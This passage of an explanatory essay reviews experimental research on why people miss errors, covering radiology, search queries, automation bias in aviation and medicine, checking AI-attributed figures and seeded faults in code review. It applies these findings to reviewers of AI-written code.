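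Chess players also think of the smothered mate themselves, from long experience, whereas a code reviewer reads a solution written by an AI. The closest parallel is a reviewer who recognises a familiar pattern and assumes that the rest of the code follows it.

### Satisfaction of search in radiology

Radiologists, like code reviewers, examine material that may contain no faults, one fault or several. Once they have found one abnormality in an image, they become more likely to miss another. They call this satisfaction of search, because the researchers who described it in the 1960s supposed that readers felt satisfied after finding something and stopped looking. In their review, *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) report that such errors can account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error. Similarly, a code reviewer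 who has just commented on a badly chosen name might be less likely to notice a boundary error ten lines below.

*Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (1990) reported the first laboratory experiment, and its design became standard. The researchers took images with a real abnormality and made copies with a simulated nodule added in a different place. The real abnormality was identical in both versions, so if readers detected it less well in the copies, the nodule was responsible.

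Early studies of chest X-rays found lower detection, but a later one did not. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum and Krupinski reported that added nodules did not affect how accurately readers detected other abnormalities, but made readers more reluctant to report them. When they reanalysed the early studies, they found the same reluctance and a real loss of accuracy. They concluded that the effect had changed, for unclear reasons. Reluctance still leads to missed findings, but it differs from failing to see them. A reluctant reader applies a stricter standard for what counts as an abnormality, and so would also raise fewer false alarms.

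Some of the laboratory evidence also overstated the effect. When an image contains two targets, people tend to find the easier one first, so the targets left to find second are harder on average than targets that appear alone. Comparing the two groups therefore produces a difference even if finding one target has no influence on finding the next. In one dataset that Adamo, Gereke and colleagues discuss, correcting for this reduced the effect from 1.63 to 0.95 standard deviations, which is still large.

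Two recent experiments that guarded against this problem found the effect again. Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, asked 34 people with breast imaging experience and 42 students to find lesions in simulated mammograms. Participants found 52.2% of lesions that appeared alone and 29.6% of comparable lesions that they had to find second. The drop was about the same for both groups. Students found 18.9% of second lesions that differed in type from the first and 36.7% of those that matched it, but type made no difference for the experienced group.

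Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, hid faint faces in photographs of forests. Sixty volunteers found 58.3% of the hardest faces when these were alone and 48.1% when the picture also contained an obvious face. Eighteen radiologists found 68.5% and 50.0%, respectively. The experiment supports the old idea that people stop searching too soon after they find something. When the volunteers missed a faint face, they had searched for about 16.5 seconds if they had found nothing, but only 12.8 seconds if they had found the obvious face. Those who tended to stop sooner after a find also showed a larger drop in the share of faint faces they found. The task put people under some time pressure, allowing an average of 30 seconds per picture.

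Stopping early cannot fully explain why people miss errors. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Samuel and colleagues in which radiologists had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. A code reviewer can likewise look at `>` without considering whether it should be `>=`, so time spent on a line is a poor measure of whether anyone checked it.

Attempts to remove the effect in radiology have mostly been disappointing. In *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities* (2016), a checklist that readers spoke aloud did not make them more willing to report further abnormalities. Berbaum and Caldwell, in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, tested computer prompts that pointed to tumours. Even prompts that were always correct did not counteract the effect on other abnormalities,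 and readers may have searched less for those.

### Narrow questions and narrow answers

Besides reading code, reviewers run it, search its documentation and, increasingly, ask an AI system about it. Each of these returns an answer to the question the reviewer chose to ask. The most extensive recent evidence on how that choice affects what people believe concerns internet searches. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) ran 21 studies, recruiting 9,906 people and retaining 8,877 after exclusions.

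In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine, nuclear energy and bitcoin, and wrote the Google search terms they would use to learn more. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated whether each term was slanted towards one side, as "caffeine health risks" is. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms were slanted, and they tended to favour what the person already believed. The correlations between belief and slant were small, from 0.13 to 0.24. In a second study, 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, and the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% said they had chosen a term to confirm their belief, and excluding them hardly changed the result.

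The next studies tested how a search term that leans to one side affects people's beliefs. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to search for one side of a topic or the other, for instance "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", so the two groups should have held similar views beforehand. Afterwards, their beliefs differed in the direction of the search term on all six topics, by between 0.29 and 1.39 standard deviations. To check whether the wording alone had swayed people, the researchers ran a study on caffeine in which participants had different terms but all saw the same balanced results. Their beliefs did not differ, so the search results must have caused the earlier differences.

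The effect also extended to behaviour. Students in the Netherlands searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about the benefits, 52% took the caffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had read about the risks.

In one study, 751 people stated their beliefs about caffeine, wrote a search term, searched and stated their beliefs again. Half searched with their own term and half had to use "caffeine health benefits and risks". Earlier beliefs predicted later ones in both groups, but less strongly in the group with the broad term (a regression coefficient of 0.55 against 0.64). This modest difference suggests that people's beliefs after searching came mostly from their earlier beliefs, whichever term they used.

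Leung and Urminsky then tried to get people to correct for this themselves. In a small study of 130 people, searching a second time did not weaken the link between earlier and later beliefs. In another study, 431 people searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. Half of them first considered how their beliefs might have differed if they had used the opposite term. This cut the gap between the two search groups from 1.67 to 0.87 points on the rating scale. As the researchers say, the remedy is insufficient, but nearly halving the gap is a substantial effect for one question.

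It probably fell short because the participants still saw only one-sided results. Someone who has read ten pages on the risks of caffeine can remember that another search would have turned up benefits, but has to guess what they are and how good the evidence is. Likewise, a reviewer who knows that the author's tests may be incomplete still doesn't know which case is missing. This may be why some reviewers overlook a vulnerability until someone warns them about it.

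The researchers built a search engine that sometimes secretly ignored people's wording, so that they saw the missing evidence without having to ask for it. In one study, 770 people searched for whether thinking abilities change with age and saw results either for their own term or for a mixture of positive and negative views. Those who saw the mixture ended up with more positive beliefs, averaging 3.88 compared with 3.28. A chatbot told to give balanced answers produced a similar difference among 793 people, 3.98 compared with 3.40. People in both studies found the broader answers no less useful or relevant.

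Leung and Urminsky take this as evidence that the bias on these topics came mainly from people not asking for the unwelcome half of a balanced answer. People could have ignored that half when they saw it, as they sometimes do on political questions, but their beliefs moved. The studies measured how far beliefs moved but not whether they became more accurate, and more positive beliefs about ageing are not necessarily more accurate.

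Accuracy is easier to judge in code, where a reviewer can check the result against a ticket or a calendar. A reviewer who asks a chatbot whether `total > 50` gives free delivery on a 60-euro order will get a correct "yes". It would help to ask for which totals the code and the ticket disagree. If the tool tried a wide range of totals unprompted, it could show the answer to a reviewer who never thought to ask. This is the programming equivalent of the broadened search results, though the studies do not show that it works for code.

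One of the 21 studies used answers from ChatGPT in place of Google results. Questions that leaned toward one side again shifted people's beliefs, even though the answers also acknowledged the opposing view. But every participant read text from ChatGPT, so the study does not show whether knowing the source made a difference.

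## Experiments on people who check automated advice

Researchers in aviation and medicine have studied how people use advice from an automated system that is usually but not always right. The terms automation bias, omission error and commission error come from this work. Most of the experiments compare advice with no advice, or good advice with bad. Few also present the same advice as coming from a person, so the research seldom separates the effect of seeing advice from the effect of believing that a machine produced it.

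### A flight simulator with an unreliable aid

For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students fly a simple simulator, half with a computer aid and half with instruments alone. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) called it the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without such help. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what is evidently the same experiment more fully.

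Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. When the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, or a gauge entered its red zone, the student had to press the correct button. There were 100 such events over eight trials of just over eight minutes each. The aid displayed a message for most events and recommended a response. Students who had the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

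The researchers made the aid fail 12 times. For six events it displayed nothing, so students could make an omission error. For the other six it recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted, so they could make a commission error.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 41% | 3% |
| Wrong recommendations followed, of 6 | 65% | not applicable |
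| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 94% | 82% |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 89% | 84% |

The discussion in Skitka's report gives the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65%, but they missed an average of 2.44 of the six, so their accuracy was 59%. Both groups' scores on these events are also slightly inflated, because any button press counted as noticing the event, whereas the other 88 events required the correct response.

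Despite its failures, the aid improved the overall score. Students who had it gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events than students without it, and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where it failed. At those rates, the aid would have stopped helping if it had failed on about one event in five, although students would probably have treated such an unreliable aid differently. Similarly, a coding agent can reduce the total number of faults in a project and still cause people to miss some that they would have noticed on their own.

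Skitka concluded that the omission errors were unique to automated settings. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because no group had a human assistant calling out the events. Students might also have stopped watching the gauges if a reliable colleague had been calling them out.

The students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overrating it does not explain why they relied on it. Those who made more errors were more likely to agree that the aid had let them offload responsibility, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong recommendations followed fewer of them. However, the students answered these questions after the flights, and those who had caught several wrong recommendations would remember more of them.

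### Professional pilots and second crew members

Professionals made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, yet in a questionnaire afterwards they said the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. What the pilots said about their checking did not match what they did, as with the chess experts who reported searching for a better move.

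Skitka tested 144 students, who flew alone or in pairs, and found that pairs did no better than individuals. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring events, but the co-pilot also had arithmetic problems to solve. On average, the crews made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six opportunities for each. Many software projects require two approvals because a second person might be expected to help.

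Telling students that they must verify every recommendation did not reliably reduce errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message. Students who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 after the normal training, but they missed just as many events that the aid didn't announce. This may be because a wrong recommendation gives people something to check at a particular moment, while an unannounced event doesn't.

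### Attention and workload

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey brought together two lines of research that had developed separately. These were work on complacency, where people monitor an automatic process too little, typically while other tasks compete for their attention, and work on automation bias, where people make wrong decisions when using an automated aid. They argued that the two problems overlap and that attention is central to both. They found both problems in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not remove complacency.

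On this view, people can follow a wrong recommendation in several ways. They may not look at the gauge. They may see that it disagrees but decide that the computer probably knows better. Or they may look at it without taking in what it shows, much as radiologists can look straight at an abnormality and miss it. Similarly, a code reviewer may never open the shop's ticket. Another may notice that `total > 50` differs from the ticket's "50 euros or more" but assume that the agent had a reason. A third may read both without noticing the difference.

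The first of these mistakes can be a sensible use of limited time when a tool does one job well, because the person can give more attention to another. Skitka's students did not visibly benefit in this way. Those with the aid may have paid less attention to the gauges, but they tracked the target, their other main task, no better than those without it. They also found the experiment just as difficult.

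### Wrong advice in medicine

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed research on automated aids, mostly in health care, and combined results from studies of clinical decision support. In its most quoted result, clinicians who received wrong advice from the system were 26% more likely to make an incorrect decision than clinicians who received no advice (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). If 20 in 100 unaided decisions were wrong, for example, about 25 in 100 would be wrong with the bad advice. The 26% is a relative increase in incorrect decisions, not the share of wrong advice that clinicians accepted.

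In Skitka's simulator, students with the aid missed more than 13 times as many unannounced events as those without it. This ratio is much larger than the medical one, partly because unaided students missed almost nothing, so a few extra misses among aided students were enough to produce a large ratio. If unaided clinicians get 40% of cases wrong, bad advice can raise their error rate at most 2.5-fold, even if every clinician follows it.

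Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in mammography, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale while seeing ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly was:

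| Experience | When the suggestion was correct | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists' experience made little difference when the suggestion was correct but a large difference when it was wrong. An organisation that judged its radiologists only by their results when the system worked well would therefore see little benefit from experience. Even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions. Some of the gap between results with correct and incorrect suggestions may reflect help from the correct ones, because the comparison doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images alone.

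A recent trial of a chatbot has the same limitation. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint, tested whether AI-trained physicians would still be vulnerable to automation bias when using the chatbot was optional. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. Researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions from ChatGPT or suggestions with serious errors added on purpose. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, and the group assigned flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

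The trial shows that physicians were still susceptible to automation bias after 20 hours of training. Because every participant had taken the course, it doesn't show how much the training helped. It also doesn't show whether physicians did worse with flawed suggestions than they would have with none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline, reports that incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below it. It also reports that correct recommendations made an accurate decision about ten times as likely. This presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.

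Experiments that vary when people see a recommendation test more directly whether seeing it early is enough to influence them. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgement. The recommendation came from an AI in both orders, so beliefs about the source cannot explain the difference. A reviewer who opens a finished pull request before thinking about the ticket also sees an answer before forming their own judgement.

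The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between job candidates. They showed little bias without suggestions, but when they saw severely biased AI recommendations, their choices matched the AI's about 90% of the time. The recommendations were simulated, which let the researchers control how biased they were.

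Evidence from real care is scarcer and less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trice in which a chatbot called PreA assisted with some consultations. An automatic classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing physicians' notes from these consultations from notes written without PreA. The researchers took this as compelling evidence that physicians had not simply adopted what the chatbot wrote. But a physician who copies a correct assessment may write much the same note as one who reaches it independently. The trial also included no planted errors, so it could not show how often physicians would have noticed an incorrect assessment.

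### Why people can catch fewer failures of a better aid

People have less reason to check an aid that rarely fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thorough review takes 20 minutes and finds half of the faulty changes, and that each missed fault leads to ten hours of work later. If one change in ten is faulty, a review saves an average of 30 minutes of later work, which is more than the review takes. If one in twenty is faulty, it saves only 15 minutes, which is less than the review takes. Reading less closely when faults are rare can therefore be reasonable, and it is bias only when people check less than the risks and the time required justify. Skitka's students probably did so, since a glance at the gauges took only a moment.

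Lower detection doesn't always mean that more faults get through. The number missed depends on both the aid and the reviewer:

```
missed faults = changes × share that are faulty × (1 − detection rate)
```

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 changes and gets 10% of them wrong. Reviewers who catch 60% of the faulty changes would miss 40. Now suppose a better agent gets only 5% wrong, but reviewers check its work less carefully. If they catch 40% of its faulty changes, they miss 30, but if they catch only 10%, they miss 45, which is more than they missed with the worse agent. They would need to catch more than 20% for the better agent to reduce the number of missed faults.

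Past performance seems to affect how much people rely on an aid. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which people accepted algorithmic advice more readily after the algorithm had performed well. In another, people relied on a system more and made more errors when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. A coding agent could build trust in the same way by handling fifty routine changes correctly before it misinterprets a difficult requirement.

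Rare faults are harder to catch, even without automated advice. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. People who seldom find a target come to expect none and decide sooner that it is absent.

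Some of those misses may have been hasty responses that people knew were wrong. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) responded with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*, which used a harder task closer to real baggage screening. Code review gives people time to change their minds, so correctable search is the better comparison. But participants in these experiments were looking for a visible object, whereas the reviewer of `total > 50` can already see the line and has to work out that it is wrong.

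Rarity may also explain part of the gap in the simulator. Students without the aid had to notice all 100 events themselves, so they were in constant practice. Students with the aid had to notice only six events unprompted in more than an hour of flying. They might have missed many of those six even if they had thought of the aid as a person, or not thought about it at all.

The same could happen in a project whose code improves for any reason. If most changes are sound, reviewers get used to finding no faults, whether a careful colleague or an AI wrote the code. Labeling changes as human-written or AI-written cannot reveal this effect if both sources are equally reliable, because reviewers would miss rare faults under either label.

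### Checking figures attributed to an AI

Beck and colleagues ran an unusually large experiment in which participants' only task was to check an AI's answers. They recruited 2,784 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online studies, to check greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables. Above each table was a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and a question asking whether it was correct. "Scope" indicates whether emissions come from a company's own operations, the energy it buys, or the rest of its supply chain.

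The researchers wrote the statements by hand, without AI, to control where the errors appeared. They knew the right answers from earlier work by experts. Each screen had instructions on which figures counted. The task resembles code review in that participants had a finished answer, the material it came from and a written rule for judging it.

The experiment varied three things independently:

- whether participants who marked a figure as wrong also had to type the correct one
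- whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% of participants would receive a bonus of £0.75, on top of the usual £1.95

Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, which were the same for everyone. Four of the figures were wrong and three were correct.

#### Requiring a correction

Participants who had to type a correct figure marked fewer figures as wrong than participants who only had to tick a box. They accepted more of the wrong figures but raised fewer false alarms about correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the tick-box group. This difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in a regression that also accounted for factors such as age, attitudes and time spent.

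The abstract gives a more worrying impression. It states that the requirement "reduced human engagement" and made people more likely to accept incorrect suggestions. The second claim is true, but the abstract leaves out the drop in false alarms and the slightly higher accuracy. Beck, Eckman and colleagues published a version of *Bias in the Loop* in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026. Its abstract no longer mentions engagement and states more plainly that participants made fewer corrections overall and accepted incorrect suggestions more often. It still leaves out how the requirement affected accuracy.

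The results suggest that the extra work made people more reluctant to object, but no worse at telling correct output from incorrect output. Whether that is harmful depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. Overall accuracy weights false alarms and missed errors equally, but in a software project a false alarm may take ten minutes to discuss, whereas a missed fault can overcharge thousands of customers. The abstract's concern about missed errors is therefore reasonable. A team that expects every objection to come with a working fix might discourage reviewers from raising doubts they cannot yet resolve, though this is an inference from an experiment that used emissions tables, in which nobody reviewed code.

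#### Early errors, bonuses and attitudes

Participants whose first three figures were all wrong checked the later ones no differently from participants whose first three were all correct. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have had firm views about AI, or may have judged each table separately. Another possibility is that many of those shown wrong figures did not notice the errors and so had no reason to become suspicious. The researchers describe no feedback on the first three answers.

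The bonus did not improve accuracy either. It may have been too small, or participants may have doubted that they would finish in the top tenth. They may also have been trying hard already but lacked the knowledge to do better.

Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had completed a seemingly unrelated survey about AI and automation. Those with more negative attitudes caught more of the wrong figures. They also objected to more of the correct ones, but their overall accuracy was higher.

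The mix of tables favoured sceptics, however. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so a person who rejected everything would have scored 57%, and a person who accepted everything 43%. If only one figure in twenty had been wrong, rejecting everything would have scored 5%, and a general readiness to object would have been a handicap. Sceptics might still be better at catching faults in a codebase where most changes are sound, but perhaps with many more false alarms. The researchers also measured attitudes rather than assigning them, so making people more sceptical might not have the same result.

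#### Errors that require the rules

The kind of error affected how often participants caught it far more than any of the three variations did. Participants caught 82% of errors in which the AI had supposedly mistyped a figure, for example by confusing two digits. They caught about 77% of errors in which the figure appeared in the table but belonged to another year or scope, and only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules to spot.

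The 31% figure is weak evidence of blind trust in AI, because it seems to depend largely on a single table, from the airline JetBlue, and another rule might have given a quite different number. Another table, from the company BlackBerry, had a correct AI answer that looked wrong to people who did not understand two ways of accounting for purchased energy. Only 21% of participants accepted it, whereas a strong tendency to defer to AI would have led most of them to accept it. Difficulty explains the results for both tables better than deference does, since in each case people judged by what they could see and got the answer wrong.

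Code review has a similar gap. A reviewer can spot a misspelt variable name from the diff alone, but has to compare the code with the ticket to spot the error in `total > 50`. On average, participants spent about as long on correct figures (55 seconds) as on incorrect ones (54 seconds).

The experiment cannot show how many errors the suggestions caused, because every participant saw a proposed figure. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that they had no condition without suggestions. The experiment also cannot show whether attributing the figures to an AI mattered, because the statements always did so.

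Beck and colleagues cite one study that compares machines with people as sources. Glickman and Sharot (2024) found that interacting with a biased AI can amplify people's own biases, and can do so more than interacting with other people. This is evidence of an effect specific to machines, but it concerns how people's judgements change over repeated interactions, not how many errors they miss when checking a single answer.

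### When people reject good advice

People can also trust automated advice too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm aversion*, asked people to forecast outcomes such as business students' performance, and to choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had seen the model make forecasts and err were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen the model outperform the human, and choosing the human's forecasts lost them money.

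Differences in method may explain why this result differs from that of Beck and colleagues, whose participants did not become more suspicious after three early errors. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people how the model's forecasts compared with the real outcomes, which made its mistakes obvious. They also asked people to choose between two forecasters, while Beck and colleagues asked for a separate verdict on each figure, with the evidence on the screen. Code reviewers may or may not know that an agent has erred. They know if they had to repair damage from its change, but not if they approved a fault that no customer has reported yet.

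Physicians also seem to underuse good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through cases using conventional resources, with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had the model may have distrusted its answers, asked it poor questions, or not consulted it enough. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial of GPT-4 that found a modest improvement on patient care tasks.

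People sometimes trust machines too much and sometimes too little. The same radiologist could accept a wrong rating from a system with a good record and refuse to use the system after an obvious failure. Beck and colleagues cite research suggesting that the difficulty of the task and people's knowledge of AI influence which tendency prevails.

Distrust of code labelled as AI-written could therefore lead reviewers to catch more faults, to reject more sound changes, or both. A reviewer who is wary of an agent may rewrite a correct function by hand and introduce a fault. Wariness alone also doesn't supply the missing rule. Most of the people who rejected the correct BlackBerry figure were suspicious of the AI's answer.

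## Experiments on code review without AI

Reviewers missed faults long before AI systems wrote code, so a missed fault in AI-written code is not in itself evidence of automation bias. Experiments with seeded faults in human-written code show how often reviewers miss them when no AI is involved.

### Detection rates

Four online experiments provide most of the figures. In each one, developers reviewed an unfamiliar Java change without being told the real purpose of the study. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, planted a security vulnerability and an ordinary bug in code for managing employees' holidays. *Less is More* (2022) used two other vulnerabilities, in code that registers users for a web service. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, put two bugs in different files to see whether file order matters.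 Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether one reviewer's comment affects what the next reviewer finds.

The table shows how many reviewers found each fault without a hint. Several involve corner cases, inputs at the edge of what a rule covers, such as the 50-euro order. Others involve null, a marker for a missing value, which can crash a program that treats it as a real value.

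| Experiment | Seeded fault | Reviewers who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Braz and colleagues | Database query open to attack | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| | Amount that could be negative | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| | Corner case | 76 of 146 (52%) |
| *Less is More* | Password written to an error log | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| | Outdated method of scrambling passwords | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Fregnan and colleagues | Corner case | 52 of 106 (49%) |
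| | Missing `break` statement | 50 of 106 (47%) |
| Spadini and colleagues | Null input, first change | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| | Corner case, first change | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| | Corner case, second change | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| | Null value, second change | 16 of 25 (64%) |

In seven of the eleven rows, fewer than half of the reviewers found the fault, so it would not by itself be remarkable if reviewers missed half of the faults in an agent's code. The rates vary too much for any one to serve as a general baseline. They range from 32% to 82% for corner cases alone, so a fair comparison between AI-written and human-written code needs the same faults in both.

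The rates also don't measure what share of faults reviewers miss in real projects. The researchers wanted faults that were neither obvious nor nearly impossible to find, and they used trial runs to check how often people found them. The changes were short, which should have made the faults easier to find, but the reviewers didn't know the code and wouldn't have to deal with the consequences of missing a fault. The rates don't account for false alarms either.

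Every reviewer in these experiments read finished code, so if seeing a solution makes people worse at checking it, as the laboratory research suggests it might, the baseline already includes that effect.

### Vulnerabilities found only after a warning

Braz and colleagues gave 80 developers code that was vulnerable to SQL injection. The program put the employee number a user typed directly into a database query, so an attacker could type part of a query instead and change what the database returned. The other 66 developers received a version that accepted an amount without checking its limits, which let a user gain by entering a negative number. Both faults come from a failure to check input, and similar code would fix them, but only SQL injection has the recognisable pattern of a textbook attack.

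After the first review, the developers answered questions about their knowledge of security. The researchers then told them that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind or where, and invited those who had not found it to look again.

| | SQL injection | Negative amount |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 | 14 |
| Found it after the warning | 13 | 7 |
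| Never found it | 15 | 45 |

According to the paper, developers were seven times more likely to find the SQL injection in the first review, but that figure is an odds ratio. The detection rates were 65% and 21%, so developers were about three times as likely to find it.

The warning didn't explain how SQL injection works, so the 13 developers who found the vulnerability only on a second reading evidently knew enough already. They most often said they had missed it at first because they needed a reminder to focus on security. After the warning, the total who had found it rose to 65 of 80, so a lack of understanding can explain at most 15 of the 28 original misses.

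The negative amount is a harder case, because most of the developers who missed it at first never found it. Still, a developer needs no security training to ask what happens if someone enters minus five. In explaining why they missed it, these developers mentioned a lack of attention 10 times, a focus on other aspects of the code 9 times, and a lack of knowledge or experience only 6 times. Another 8 mentions came from developers who had mistaken the ordinary corner-case bug for the vulnerability.

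On balance, the results suggest that developers missed vulnerabilities more because they were not looking for them than because they did not understand them, at least for SQL injection. Braz and colleagues give knowledge more weight. Three-quarters of the developers who missed a vulnerability in the first review also missed it after the warning, and several measures of security knowledge and practice were related to detection. The two explanations are also hard to separate, since someone who knows what an attack looks like knows what to look for.

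No group reread the code without a warning, so some of the 20 later finds could have come from reading it twice. Nobody reported the corner-case bug on the second reading, which suggests that rereading alone did little, although people looking for a vulnerability may have noticed an ordinary bug without reporting it. *Less is More* provides firmer evidence because it assigned security instructions at random. The groups that received them found the two vulnerabilities about 46% and 62% of the time, compared with 3% and 21% without instructions.

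The uninstructed developers in that experiment gave different reasons for missing each of the two faults. Only one noticed the password in the error log, and that developer worked for a bank that warns its staff about such logging. The others most often said they had been focusing on something other than security. One had been thinking about structure and readability, but added, "Even so, I would probably have missed that one anyways." For the outdated scrambling method, MD5, the most common reason was a lack of knowledge or experience. Reviewers need to already know that MD5 is no longer safe, whereas they can work out that a password doesn't belong in a log.

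Labeling code as AI-generated gives reviewers a much vaguer warning than the ones in these experiments, because the label doesn't indicate whether the code contains a fault or what kind of fault to look for.

### Faults in the last file

Review tools usually list the changed files in alphabetical order, and many reviewers start at the top. Fregnan and colleagues asked 106 developers to review a change with five files of similar length. One file set a discount according to a customer's membership level. Its documentation gave customers at levels 2 to 4 a discount of 10%, but the code read:

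```
if (membershipLevel > 2 && membershipLevel < 5) {
    discountRate = 0.1;
}
```

The code leaves out level 2, just as the shop's `total > 50` leaves out an order of exactly 50 euros. The second fault was in a list of shipping rates by country. A missing `break` after the UK entry made the program apply the British rate and then double the cost, as it would for a country not on the list.

The discount file came first and the shipping file last for 56 developers, and the two were swapped for the other 50. The researchers renamed the files so that both orders looked alphabetical.

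| Fault | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The paper reports 64% lower odds of finding the corner case in the last file. Odds compare the people who found a fault with the people who didn't:

```
odds when first:  34 / 22 = 1.55
odds when last:   18 / 32 = 0.56
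ratio:            0.56 / 1.55 = 0.36, which is 64% lower
```

The detection rate itself fell by 25 percentage points, or about 41%, but *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) describes the developers as 64% less likely to detect defects in the last file. It also doesn't mention that the result held for only one of the two faults.

For the missing `break`, the difference was not statistically significant. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that this fault takes less effort to find because an experienced reviewer can recognise the pattern without fully understanding the code, whereas finding the discount error requires comparing the condition with the documentation. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The detection rate for the missing `break` was still nine points lower in the last file, and an experiment of this size could easily fail to confirm a real difference that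 small.

The developers had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Fregnan and colleagues think that attention may decline during a review, or that the earlier files may use up working memory. After seeing the faults, 73% of the participants said that the position of the corner case had not affected whether they found it. Developers seem more willing to accept the general idea that file order affects reviews, since 64% of the 1,355 survey respondents in *Breaking the Alphabet* were concerned that the default order may make them miss bugs.

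Developers who found one of the two faults were no less likely to find the other. Of the 106, 26 found both and 30 found neither, about as expected if the two were unrelated. Braz and colleagues likewise found no significant link between finding the corner case and finding the vulnerability. These results show no sign of satisfaction of search, the tendency to stop looking after the first find, which radiologists report. But they are a weak test of it, because careful reviewers tend to find more of everything, which could hide the effect. The radiology experiments avoided this problem by adding and removing the first abnormality.

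Records from real projects show a similar but smaller pattern. Fregnan and colleagues found that in 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, files later in the order received fewer comments, even after adjusting for the number of changed lines and whether a file contained tests. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) found that across 330,343 pull requests, 56.7% of files in first position were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of files in thirtieth position.

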